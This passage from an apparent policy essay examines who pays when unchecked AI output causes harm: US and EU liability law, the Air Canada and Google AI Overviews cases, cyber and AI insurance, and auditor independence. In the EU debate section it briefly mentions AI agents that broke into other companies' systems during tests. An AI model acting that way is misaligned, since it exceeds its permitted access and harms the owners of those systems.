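This resembles the free riding in Varian's model, but the agents had nothing to gain by doing less work. They neglected the program as a whole because nobody had made them responsible for it. Liability would not change the agents' incentives, but it would give the firm a reason to organise them better. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. The sepsis result partly reflects a choice to save money, so it does not show how often teams miss plain mistakes.

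### Which kinds of work resemble software

| Type of work | Who bears most of the loss | What checking involves | Comparison with software security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof in Lean | People who rely on the result | Computers check the steps and experts read the statement | Weak |
| Forecast for a firm's own use | The firm | The firm compares it with later results | Weak |
| Code in a widely used free library | The library's users | Volunteers review reports and write fixes | Close |
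| Program made for one customer | The customer and the people it serves | Someone has to know the customer's rules | Close, but harder to check cheaply |
| Advice based on judgement | Clients and people affected by their decisions | Experts often disagree, and AI judges do little better than chance | AI probably makes matters worse |

AI probably makes matters worse for advice because it produces convincing reports quickly without making them much easier to judge. When a program is made for one customer, nobody else shares the cost of checking it. A vendor that spends $1 million on checking a program with ten million users spends 10 cents per user, while the billing firm spends $30,000 on a single customer. As AI makes custom programs cheaper to write, more software will be made for one customer.

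Separate programs can still share faults if the same AI model wrote them. Healey and colleagues note that attackers can succeed on a large scale when nearly all computers have the same vulnerabilities. A blind spot in a popular AI model could likewise put the same tariff fault into thousands of billing programs. When a vendor finds a flaw in ordinary software, it can write a single patch that works for every copy. The AI developer could improve its model for future work, but each firm would still have to find and repair the fault in the programs it had already sold.

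## Who is liable today when unchecked AI output does harm?

If the billing program cut off 2,000 households in the United States, they would probably recover little of their $1 million in losses from the software firm and almost nothing from the developer of the AI system that wrote the code. In the European Union, a law that applies from 9 December 2026 could make the software firm pay for spoiled food, but probably not for missed work or hotel rooms.

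Courts have been tougher on companies that present AI output to the public. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled. In May 2026 a German court barred Google from repeating false claims that its AI search summaries had made about two publishers.

### Why software vendors rarely paid

Suppose the average household's $500 loss consists of $100 of spoiled food, $250 in lost wages and $150 for a hotel. The household has no contract with the software firm, so it would have to sue in tort, the branch of law that covers harm even when the parties have no agreement.

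The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that in most of the US the maker of a faulty product has to pay strangers for injuries and damaged property but not for purely financial losses. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, notes that tort law generally treats bad code the same way. The rule stops one accident from producing endless claims, such as those from every shop in a city that loses a day's sales in a power cut. The rule would probably also exclude the wages and the hotel bill, leaving the household with a claim for $100 of food.

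Even that claim would be uncertain, because strict liability usually applies only to products, and US courts have disagreed about whether software is one. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that a publisher did not have to compensate two readers who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on its guidebook, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The court suggested that software might be one. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product, but only for faults in its design, not for the ideas it expressed. A court is less likely to apply strict liability to a program written for one customer, because it looks more like a service.

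Negligence would also be hard to prove. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that lawyers have struggled to say how much care a software developer owes. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 123 articles on the subject and put the choice of standard among the first questions any liability law has to answer. The firm could also argue that the electricity supplier, not the program, cut off the power.

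The household does have a contract with the supplier, but US utilities often limit what they owe for interruptions. The supplier could try to recover its costs from the software firm, whose licence, like most, probably disclaims nearly all liability. Car sellers used similar disclaimers until US courts began refusing to enforce them against injured consumers in the 1960s. Software vendors kept theirs, probably because software failures usually cost money and rarely injure anyone.

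If every household won its claim for food, the firm would bear 20% of the harm. On the figures used earlier, that is enough to make it pay an engineer to read the code but not to make it pay for tests. Few households would sue over $100, so in practice US law gives the firm little reason to do either.

### What AI developers leave to their customers

The software firm might try to pass its losses on to the AI developer, but developers' contracts usually prevent this. Under its 2024 consumer terms, OpenAI supplied the service "as is", told users to check the output for accuracy, and capped its own liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. Under a similar cap, a software firm that had spent $6,000 on an AI coding system could recover at most $6,000, or 0.6% of the harm.

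Such terms give the operator a reason to check the output, and the operator is often the right party to do it. But they also give the developer less reason to make its system more accurate, which is the drawback of operator liability in De Chiara and colleagues' model.

Developers do accept some risks. In 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they would cover business customers' legal losses from certain copyright claims. A developer might therefore cover a claim that its AI copied someone else's billing code, but it would not cover payments lost because the code was faulty. Developers can reduce the copyright risk by choosing training data and filtering output, but they know little about the tariffs each customer's billing code must apply.

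Companies that offer AI agents to their customers can use contracts in the same way. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. This gives customers a reason to watch what the agent does, but the bank is probably better able to test it beforehand.

### The US plan to make vendors pay

In March 2023 the Biden administration proposed to change who pays for insecure software. Its *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) argued that vendors used their market position to disclaim all liability, which reduced their incentive to test products before release. The administration planned to work with Congress on a law that would stop vendors with market power from disclaiming liability. The law would protect vendors that followed good development practices (a "safe harbour"), and volunteers who wrote open-source components would not have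 to pay.

The legal scholar Jim Dempsey told Lawfare, a site about law and national security, that about 80% of the strategy continued earlier policy, but that its call for liability broke with decades of policy. Schneier (2023), in *New National Cybersecurity Strategy*, wrote that he had been arguing for vendor liability since at least 2003.

Congress did not pass such a law. In March 2026 the Trump administration published a new strategy with about three pages of substance. According to the law firm DWT (2026), it does not discuss new regulations or increased liability for US companies. The administration had already abandoned a plan for stricter security requirements on software sold to the government. In a sentence of the strategy quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, the administration does promise to "address liability", but it also promises to reduce the burden of regulation, so "address"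 probably means reducing companies' liability.

The 2023 plan would have done little for the 2,000 households anyway, because it concerned security, and no attacker caused the billing fault. A firm can follow every recommended security practice and still mishandle a change of tariff. Musser criticises US reform proposals for focusing on flaws that hackers exploit, partly because it is technically unclear which flaws count as security flaws.

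A law that covered every kind of flaw could produce enormous claims. Another article on Lawfare points out that all of a vendor's customers receive the same code, so one flaw can cause losses greater than the vendor's annual revenue within hours. CrowdStrike had revenue of about $3.1 billion in the financial year before its outage, which Parametrix estimated cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion. Claims on that scale could bankrupt a vendor and hurt the customers who rely on its products.

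### What the new EU directive covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), treats software as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. It applies to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. The original text had 9 December, so neither the new law nor the old one, which covers only products sold before the 9th, would have covered a product launched on that day. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.

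Under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), only people can claim compensation, not companies. They can recover losses from death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property and destroyed data, but not from damage to property used only for work or the loss of data used for work. The recitals, which explain how to read the rules, make clear that AI systems count as products, including those that customers use online. They also state that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give anyone a claim under the directive.

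The directive also does not count information as a product, so it does not cover mistakes in a court filing or consultancy report written by an AI system. But the system itself is a product, so someone injured after following its medical advice might argue that the system was defective. The recitals don't settle whether a wrong answer is a defect in the system or just wrong information.

| Faulty AI-produced work | Loss | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
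|---|---|---|
| Billing program | A household's spoiled food | Probably |
| Billing program | A household's lost wages and hotel bill | Probably not, because these are purely financial |
| Billing program | The supplier's reconnection costs | No, because the supplier is a company |
| Program that controls home heating | Burst pipes in a family's house | Yes, if the program was unsafe |
| Court filing with invented cases | A lost lawsuit | No |
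| Free library that volunteers maintain | Deleted family photographs | Not from the volunteers, but possibly from a company that built the library into its product |

Even the claim for food could fail. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and the recitals distinguish this from fitness for use. The software firm could argue that its program was bad at billing but not unsafe. The households could reply that a program used to decide whose power to cut off has to be safe.

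If the households win, the software firm cannot rely on its licence, because the directive bars contracts from limiting a manufacturer's liability to an injured person. It also cannot pay less because the supplier should have tested the program. The households might also be able to claim from the supplier, which was best placed to catch the tariff fault, because the definition of a manufacturer includes a company that "has a product designed".

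The AI developer would probably not be liable. A company that makes a defective component is liable along with the manufacturer of the whole product, but the AI coding system wrote the billing program and is not a component of it. If the software firm had built the developer's model into the program to answer customers' questions, and the model was defective, the developer could be liable too.

If all 2,000 households recovered the cost of their food, the software firm would pay $200,000, or 20% of the harm. That is the same share as in the US example, but these claims are more likely to succeed. If only half claimed, the firm would pay 10% of the harm, and its cheapest option would be not to check at all. The firm's incentive to check therefore depends largely on whether consumer groups bring claims for many households at once, which the directive allows.

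### What a victim has to prove

A household still has to prove that it suffered damage, that the program was defective and that the defect caused the damage. It has probably never seen the program, but once it shows that its claim is plausible, a court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence and may have the firm compile new documents from its records. If the firm refuses, the court will presume that the program was defective.

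A court will also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity makes the case too hard to prove, the household needs to show only that the product was probably defective, or that the defect probably caused the damage. According to the European Union, someone who sues over an AI system does not have to explain how the system works. The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

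These rules make it riskier for a firm to keep poor records, because a firm without records of its tests will struggle to rebut a presumption that the program was defective.

The firm has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. It does not matter whether the firm itself knew how to find the defect. Running the old and new billing programs side by side would have revealed the tariff fault, so this defence would fail. The defence may matter more for errors that no available test or AI reviewer can find. Member states may remove it for some kinds of product.

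A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to claim normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear, so a firm whose error stays hidden long enough will never have to pay for it.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims under national law. These claims can cover some losses that the product directive leaves out, such as those from discrimination. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its drive to simplify EU law. Victims of purely financial loss still depend on each country's own rules, which vary widely.

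The European Parliament argued about reviving the proposal in October 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members wanted AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act already provided a full set of rules, parts of which were not yet in force. Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's technology policy, also considers the AI Act sufficient, according to *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026).

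The AI Act requires companies to take precautions, and regulators can fine those that don't. These fines give companies a reason to check, but the money goes to the state rather than the victim.

Much of the October debate concerned AI agents that had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The product directive offers little help in such cases, because a developer is not liable for a product that it has neither sold nor put into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, therefore wants a liability law that also covers testing and development.

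### When a company's AI speaks to the public

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity" (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*).

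A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the airline's website against another. Moffatt could recover a purely financial loss because the law makes an exception for careless statements that the speaker should expect people to rely on. The tribunal was also cheap enough to make a claim of that size worthwhile. Its decision does not bind other courts.

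California has since barred a version of Air Canada's defence. From January 2026, a defendant there who developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The German case concerned people who had not used the AI. In January 2026 someone searched Google for a publisher's name and the German word for "scam". The AI Overview, a summary that appears above the search results, answered that the publisher was known for dubious business practices and connected it to companies that ran subscription traps. None of the web pages it cited made that connection, and the first one did not mention the publisher.

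*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German courts had previously treated search engines as intermediaries, liable only after someone had told them of an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court treated the summary as Google's own statement, because Google's system had rewritten its sources and added claims found in none of them.

Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, the court replied that the summary was a complete answer with no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to look further. German press law already holds newspapers responsible for front-page statements that readers may take at face value. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link, and that Google itself could compare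 its summaries with their sources.

Economic theory supports the court. A reader who would lose money by believing a false summary has some reason to check it. In this case the false summary harmed the publishers, and readers had almost nothing to gain by checking it to protect the publishers' reputation.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction, so it does not compensate the publishers. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time it repeats one of the banned claims, and must pay 80% of the legal costs. Because the publishers had complained in February and a similar summary still appeared eight days later, the court did not need to decide whether Google must check its summaries before anyone complains. The ruling gives Google a strong reason to correct errors that people report, but a weaker one to find them first. It also gives no remedy to readers who act on a wrong answer.

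Google told The Decoder that the overwhelming majority of its summaries were accurate and that the decision was not final (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). Within days the company said it would appeal (Nieuws.nl, *Google gaat in beroep tegen Duitse AI-aansprakelijkheid*, 2026). Other German courts have reached similar conclusions. In 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that Google could be liable for a false summary, but it dismissed the case because the summary was not false. A Hamburg court held a company responsible for something a chatbot made up. The Federal Court of Justice can consider the issue in another case, from Hamm, which concerns unfair competition law.

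### Lawyers and other professionals

A lawyer who relies on AI remains responsible for the work. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised that lawyers must check AI output as thoroughly as the task and the tool require. A client who loses money through a lawyer's carelessness can usually sue for malpractice, and the rule against recovering purely financial losses does not normally apply. This gives the lawyer a reason to check the work on the client's behalf. Opposing parties usually cannot sue the lawyer for malpractice, so they depend on courts to penalise invented citations.

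Doctors owe patients a similar duty, and courts usually judge them by what competent colleagues would do. That standard may fall if most doctors come to accept AI results without checking them, because a doctor who does the same could argue that this is normal practice.

Programmers have no equivalent duty in most of the US, where courts have generally refused to recognise "computer malpractice". The lawyer who drafts the billing firm's contract could be held to stricter rules on careless work than the engineer whose program cuts off 2,000 homes.

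### Should AI developers pay for their customers' errors?

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 take opposite approaches to liability. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design. The RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the system to serve a client, provided that the developer publishes details about how the model works. Professionals would then have more reason than developers to check the output. De Chiara and colleagues' model suggests that this approach could work if the published details let professionals judge how accurate a system is.

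An earlier bill, the FAIRR Act, would have made AI developers liable when customers used their systems to break securities law, unless the developers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The Cato Institute argues that this would create worse incentives. It says a stockbroker that uses a general AI model can prevent violations more cheaply than the developer, because the stockbroker has compliance staff who know the rules. It expects that victims would still sue the developer, which has more money, and that careless users would leave the developer to pay for their violations. It also quotes the economist Tyler Cowen, who thinks AI companies would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for everything their systems produce.

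Schneier and Sanders want companies to be liable for what their AI systems tell people, as they would be for what human employees say. Otherwise a company could escape liability by replacing its writers or doctors with AI. They accept that some AI services would become unprofitable and disappear, because they see no reason for the law to protect untrustworthy ones.

Much of this disagreement is about different companies. Air Canada used a chatbot to deal with its customers, and Cato's stockbroker uses AI in its business, so under both arguments the company that uses the AI would be responsible. Google both developed and used the AI that wrote its summaries. The two sides disagree more clearly about how much it matters if liability drives useful services off the market.

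Full liability could lead a company to withdraw a service even when its benefits exceed its harm. Suppose an AI search summary saves its reader 3 cents' worth of time, earns Google 1 cent from advertising and causes an average of 2 cents of harm to other people. The benefits exceed the harm by 2 cents, but if Google were fully liable, it would lose 1 cent on each summary. It would withdraw the feature unless it could cheaply make the summaries more accurate or get readers to pay. Nobody has measured the average harm of real summaries. Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, but this assumes that every search produces a summary, and they accept that most of the errors are harmless.

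The Cato Institute also argues that even a non-expert can usually avoid breaking securities law more cheaply than the developer can prevent the violation, because legal advice on one known activity costs less than guarding against every possible violation. This is probably right for unusual errors, such as misunderstanding one supplier's tariff rules, but it is less convincing when many users face the same error. If 100,000 users each had to spend $50 to catch a mistake that the developer could remove for $1 million, they would spend $5 million in total, five times what the developer would.

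## Can insurers and independent auditors make firms check?

An insurer that has to pay for a firm's errors has a reason to make the firm check its work. Independent auditors could also make firms check if their reports were honest. But for about two decades, insurers that covered cyberattacks asked little about their customers' security. Auditors tend to be lenient when the company they audit chooses and pays them. In an experiment in India, where factories could not choose their auditors, false reports of compliance with pollution limits fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less.

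### How insurance could pay for checking

An insurer can charge careful firms less, inspect their work, or refuse to pay if they skipped an agreed precaution. Suppose the billing firm described earlier had to pay for all $1 million of harm and insured itself for the full amount. Leaving out the insurer's overheads and profit, a premium that matches the risk equals the expected harm:

| Checking before sale | Cost of checking | Premium that matches the risk | Total | Total if every firm pays $40,000 |
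|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| An engineer reads the code | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Reading, plus tests written with the supplier | $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | $70,000 |

If the premium matches the risk, the firm runs the tests, which is also best for society. If the insurer instead charges every firm $40,000, this firm does best by checking nothing. The insurer then expects to pay out $100,000 and has to raise its price, which makes the insurance a bad deal for firms that do check.

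To set the right premium, the insurer has to know what checking the firm did. A questionnaire is cheap, but the firm may exaggerate. An inspection is more reliable, but the tests save only $10,000 overall compared with reading alone, and an inspection that cost more than that would cancel the saving. Inspecting one program in five would be much cheaper and could still deter lying if the penalty were large enough.

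The insurer could also wait until something goes wrong, and refuse to pay if the firm had not run the tests it promised. That would give the firm a strong reason to run them. But if the firm skipped them anyway and had only $200,000, the households would not recover most of their losses.

A firm with so little money may not want insurance. Without it, the billing firm's cheapest choice is to have an engineer read the code and risk its $200,000, at an expected cost of $18,000. Its cheapest choice with full insurance costs $40,000, so it will go uninsured unless a customer or the law requires cover.

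### What cyber insurers asked for

In 2001 Schneier predicted that every organisation would buy network security insurance and that insurers would give discounts for secure systems. In *Does insurance have a future in governing cybersecurity?*, Woods and Moore compared such predictions with what had happened by about 2019. They drew on earlier studies and interviewed nine underwriters (the people who decide whom to insure and at what price) at the Lloyd's of London insurance market.

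In one of those studies, Romanosky and his colleagues examined 235 documents about cyber insurance that insurers had filed with US regulators. They found that 45% of the pricing formulas left out the customer's security. According to the study's abstract, quoted in Schneier's *Analyzing Cyber Insurance Policies* (2017), many insurers charged a flat rate based on expected loss. Others adjusted that rate for the customer's revenue or industry, and only the more sophisticated ones used answers to questions about security. Application forms collected "only very rudimentary information" about customers' technology. Large customers often skipped the form and answered underwriters' questions in a meeting or phone call.

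Insurers' discounts for good security were small. One underwriter told Woods and Moore that keeping good logs would not earn a customer 10% off. Most security measures cost far more than they saved in premiums, so a discount could influence only a company already close to buying them.

Insurers also imposed few security conditions. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* describes three early policies that excluded losses if the customer had not taken reasonable steps to maintain its security. Woods and Moore found that such terms had become rare. In one unusual case, an insurer refused to pay Cottage Health System because it had left factory settings unchanged and used software so old that patches no longer existed. Cottage had said otherwise in its application. Many people in the industry thought Cottage should have negotiated the security terms out of its contract.

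### Why the pricing was crude

Competition explains part of this. Brokers, who help companies buy insurance, sent customers to the insurers that asked the fewest questions, so an insurer that asked harder ones risked losing customers. A broker usually earns a percentage of the premium. At 10%, the broker earns $5,000 on a $50,000 policy without security conditions and $3,000 on a $30,000 policy with strict ones.

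Insurers could have agreed on a common standard, as the card networks did for shops that handle card data, but Woods and Moore think competition law would probably forbid it. Insurers also had little evidence about which security measures worked. A property insurer knows fire doors reduce losses, but security vendors had not been able to show the same for their products.

A cyber insurer also covers only some of its customer's losses, so the customer may already have more reason than the insurer to prevent an attack. But the insurer covers many companies. If better security at one of them also protects the others, the insurer gains from the protection of all of them, while that company considers only its own. None of the nine underwriters mentioned this benefit.

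Insurers were more useful after an attack. They provided lawyers and other specialists to limit the damage, and all the underwriters thought this reduced losses. An insurer can see these savings more easily than it can count attacks that never happened.

### What ransomware changed

A wave of expensive ransomware claims ended the easy terms. Woods argues in *A Turning Point for Cyber Insurance* that lax insurers had been winning customers until then, and that ransomware created an opportunity for insurers that could price risk accurately. According to ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, applicants could now expect insurers to require evidence that they used at least multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Insurers also asked about backups, staff training and tools that detect attacks on individual computers.

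It is less clear that these demands reduced losses. Aon, a large insurance broker, reports that ransomware became steadily more frequent between mid-2022 and mid-2024. Over the same period, customers reported slightly more weaknesses in their detection tools, partly because Aon had begun to collect better data. Weak security was more closely linked to attacks at small and medium-sized companies than at large ones. Criminals also change their methods from year to year, so these trends cannot show how many attacks there would have been without the insurers' demands.

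The Geneva Association (2026), which represents insurers, takes a more favourable view, concluding that insurers pay claims and influence their customers' security. It cites a study in which 92% of the incidents customers reported were covered by their policies. But an insurer can accept a claim and still pay only part of the loss. A consultant at PwC told Cybersecurity Dive that customers were recovering a smaller share of their losses than before, often after disputes about whether they had used multi-factor authentication.

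### Cover for AI errors

Most insurance for AI errors is "silent", meaning that an ordinary policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. An insurer that does not know it is covering AI errors cannot charge less to firms that check for them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would benefit if insurers replaced silent cover with specialist policies.

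Some insurers have responded by excluding AI. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, wrote a broader exclusion that applies to almost any claim arising from the use of AI. An exclusion leaves the firm to bear its own losses, which gives a wealthy firm more reason to check. But the billing firm would still risk only its $200,000, and no insurer would ask about its tests.

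Other insurers now sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's back policies against chatbot errors. Some of the Lloyd's policies, sold by a start-up called Armilla, pay only if a system performs worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. Such a policy could pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, but if accuracy stayed at 95%, it would not pay for the one answer in 20 that was wrong. The assessment gives the customer a reason to watch for a decline, but not to catch the errors expected from the start.

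The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company requires customers to pass an audit against its own standard for AI agents. Trout and colleagues want insurers in general to test customers' systems repeatedly, because past claims are a poor guide to risk when AI changes so quickly. They also want customers to keep records that would let investigators trace an error, though most of this is still a proposal.

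Many underwriters may not realise how little their customers check. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only a fifth of businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, and a system can be adequate without being mature, so the gap between the two figures may overstate how mistaken underwriters are.

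### Why insurers need someone to be liable

Liability insurance covers only what the insured firm legally owes, so even an accurately priced premium leaves out harm the firm isn't liable for. If the billing firm has to pay for spoiled food but not for lost wages or hotel rooms, running the tests would cut that premium by only $6,000, far less than the tests cost.

Insurers could probably price AI risk before governments make clear who is liable, although Hadfield and Freedman argue in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that they cannot. Insurers covered satellite launches before they had a record of losses to price from, and they could charge extra for legal uncertainty. But careful and careless firms alike would pay the extra charge, which weakens the reward for checking. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, also count uncertain liability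 law among the obstacles to AI insurance.

Insurance for workplace accidents is a hopeful precedent. In the early 1900s, US law clarified employers' liability for injuries to workers and required employers to insure against them. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Trout and colleagues credit insurers with part of that fall, but machines were also becoming safer.

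### When many customers fail at once

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay out $10 million a year. If the firms' errors are independent, claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years, so the insurer needs only a modest reserve. If all the firms use the same AI model and any fault affects them all at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer would need $1 billion available to cover the claims.

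Real losses would lie between these extremes. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of AI deployments. They recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of those models until they can estimate those losses better. Such a clause could leave firms uninsured for the errors that a second AI reviewer is most likely to miss, if the reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the model that did the work.

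Trout and colleagues estimate that private insurers could cover a catastrophe costing at least tens of billions of dollars. Governments would have to share larger losses, as the US government does for terrorism.

### When the audited company pays the auditor

An auditor does not pay for the harm it fails to prevent, so its incentives depend on who hires it. Anderson describes this effect in security evaluations. Under an early US standard, the Orange Book, the government evaluated the products it planned to use. The European scheme that followed made vendors pay for evaluations, as did the later international scheme, the Common Criteria. Vendors then looked for the evaluator that would ask the fewest questions or charge the least.

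Evaluators needed a licence, and the threat of losing it was supposed to keep them honest. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed evaluations and found none satisfactory. Disputed cases are probably worse than average, but he also saw no effective process for removing bad evaluators. A certificate could even leave users worse off. If a user claimed that someone had forged a digital signature, a court might be less willing to make the vendor disclose how a certified product worked.

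Edelman (2009) measured the problem for websites in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that websites could display to reassure visitors. Edelman compared TRUSTe's members with about half a million popular sites, using data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor had registered at each site with a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and had tested the site's downloads for spyware.

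| Sites | Number | Share that SiteAdvisor's tests found untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With the stricter BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |

Untrustworthy sites had more to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe did little to keep them out. It had withdrawn two seals in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led it to require a change to a member's site. Edelman found a smaller but still significant difference when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, so the complexity of members' sites does not fully explain the result.

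TRUSTe (2006) responded to an earlier version of the study by saying that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy and did not forbid all the behaviour SiteAdvisor tested for, but visitors who saw the seal were unlikely to know that.

The stricter seal did better in the table, although with only three untrustworthy sites the difference could be chance. BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, so its process was slow. Few sites joined, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. A strict certifier can therefore lose to a lenient one if customers cannot tell their seals apart.

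### An experiment with factory audits

The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions three times a year and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it for two years, while the rest kept the old system.

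In the new scheme, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, rather than letting the factory choose, and paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

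Under the old system, factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than the cost of doing one properly, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that only 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

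Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the repeat measurements showed it. The new scheme cut that gap to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and also reported more pollution under the new one, so better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the whole change.

Factories in the new scheme responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories outside the scheme. (A standard deviation measures how much readings vary.) The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories outside the scheme, and falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

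The share of readings within the legal limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most reason to cut pollution because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. On one measure of water pollution, a fall of 0.21 standard deviations is about 43 milligrams per litre. Some factories averaged 191 milligrams per litre against a limit of 30, so they could improve that much and still be far over the limit.

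Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. But auditors in the scheme had already reported more pollution in the first year, before any bonus, and measuring properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees, more than the 17,500-rupee gap between the highest and lowest fees. So auditors probably also cared about keeping their licences or their place in the scheme.

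J-PAL, a research network that includes the four economists, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that Gujarat's regulator issued new rules in 2015 requiring random assignment of auditors.

### Licensed verifiers for AI

Several US proposals would have private organisations check AI developers. The idea builds on *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020). A government would decide what results it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each company would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. Clark and Hadfield warn that regulators and companies could collude, as they say happened with credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They cite private certifiers of medical devices as a more hopeful example.

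Fathom, a non-profit that Freedman co-founded, has turned a version of this into model legislation. It calls the private checkers independent verification organisations. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, describes where such proposals stood in July:

| Place | Status in July 2026 | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Before the House | The largest developers would have to hire licensed verifiers |
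| California | Failed | Certified developers would have had a shield from liability |
| Connecticut | Enacted | A pilot with up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court |
| Virginia | Under study | A state commission is examining the idea |

A bill in Ohio would make courts presume that a verified developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise. This would give developers a reason to seek verification. It would also make a lenient certificate more harmful, because the victim would have to prove the verifier wrong.

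Weil mainly objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers. A verifier that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, and competition makes this worse. A liability shield would also lead developers to do only what earned the certificate, much as US shops bought chip readers and did little else.

Hadfield and Freedman reply that verifiers, not developers, would design and run the tests, and that the government could withdraw the licence of any verifier that lost its independence. They also argue that elected governments should decide which risks are acceptable, and that developers and insurers cannot do this for them.

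The threat of losing a licence has not worked well on its own. Anderson did not find it sufficient, and Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though the regulator could remove them. A state that licensed AI verifiers could copy the Gujarat scheme by assigning them at random, paying them from a levy on developers and repeating some of their tests. Developers could then no longer reward a lenient verifier, but they also could not choose one with better methods, so the scheme would remove the competition that Clark and Hadfield want.

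### Should AI developers have to insure themselves?

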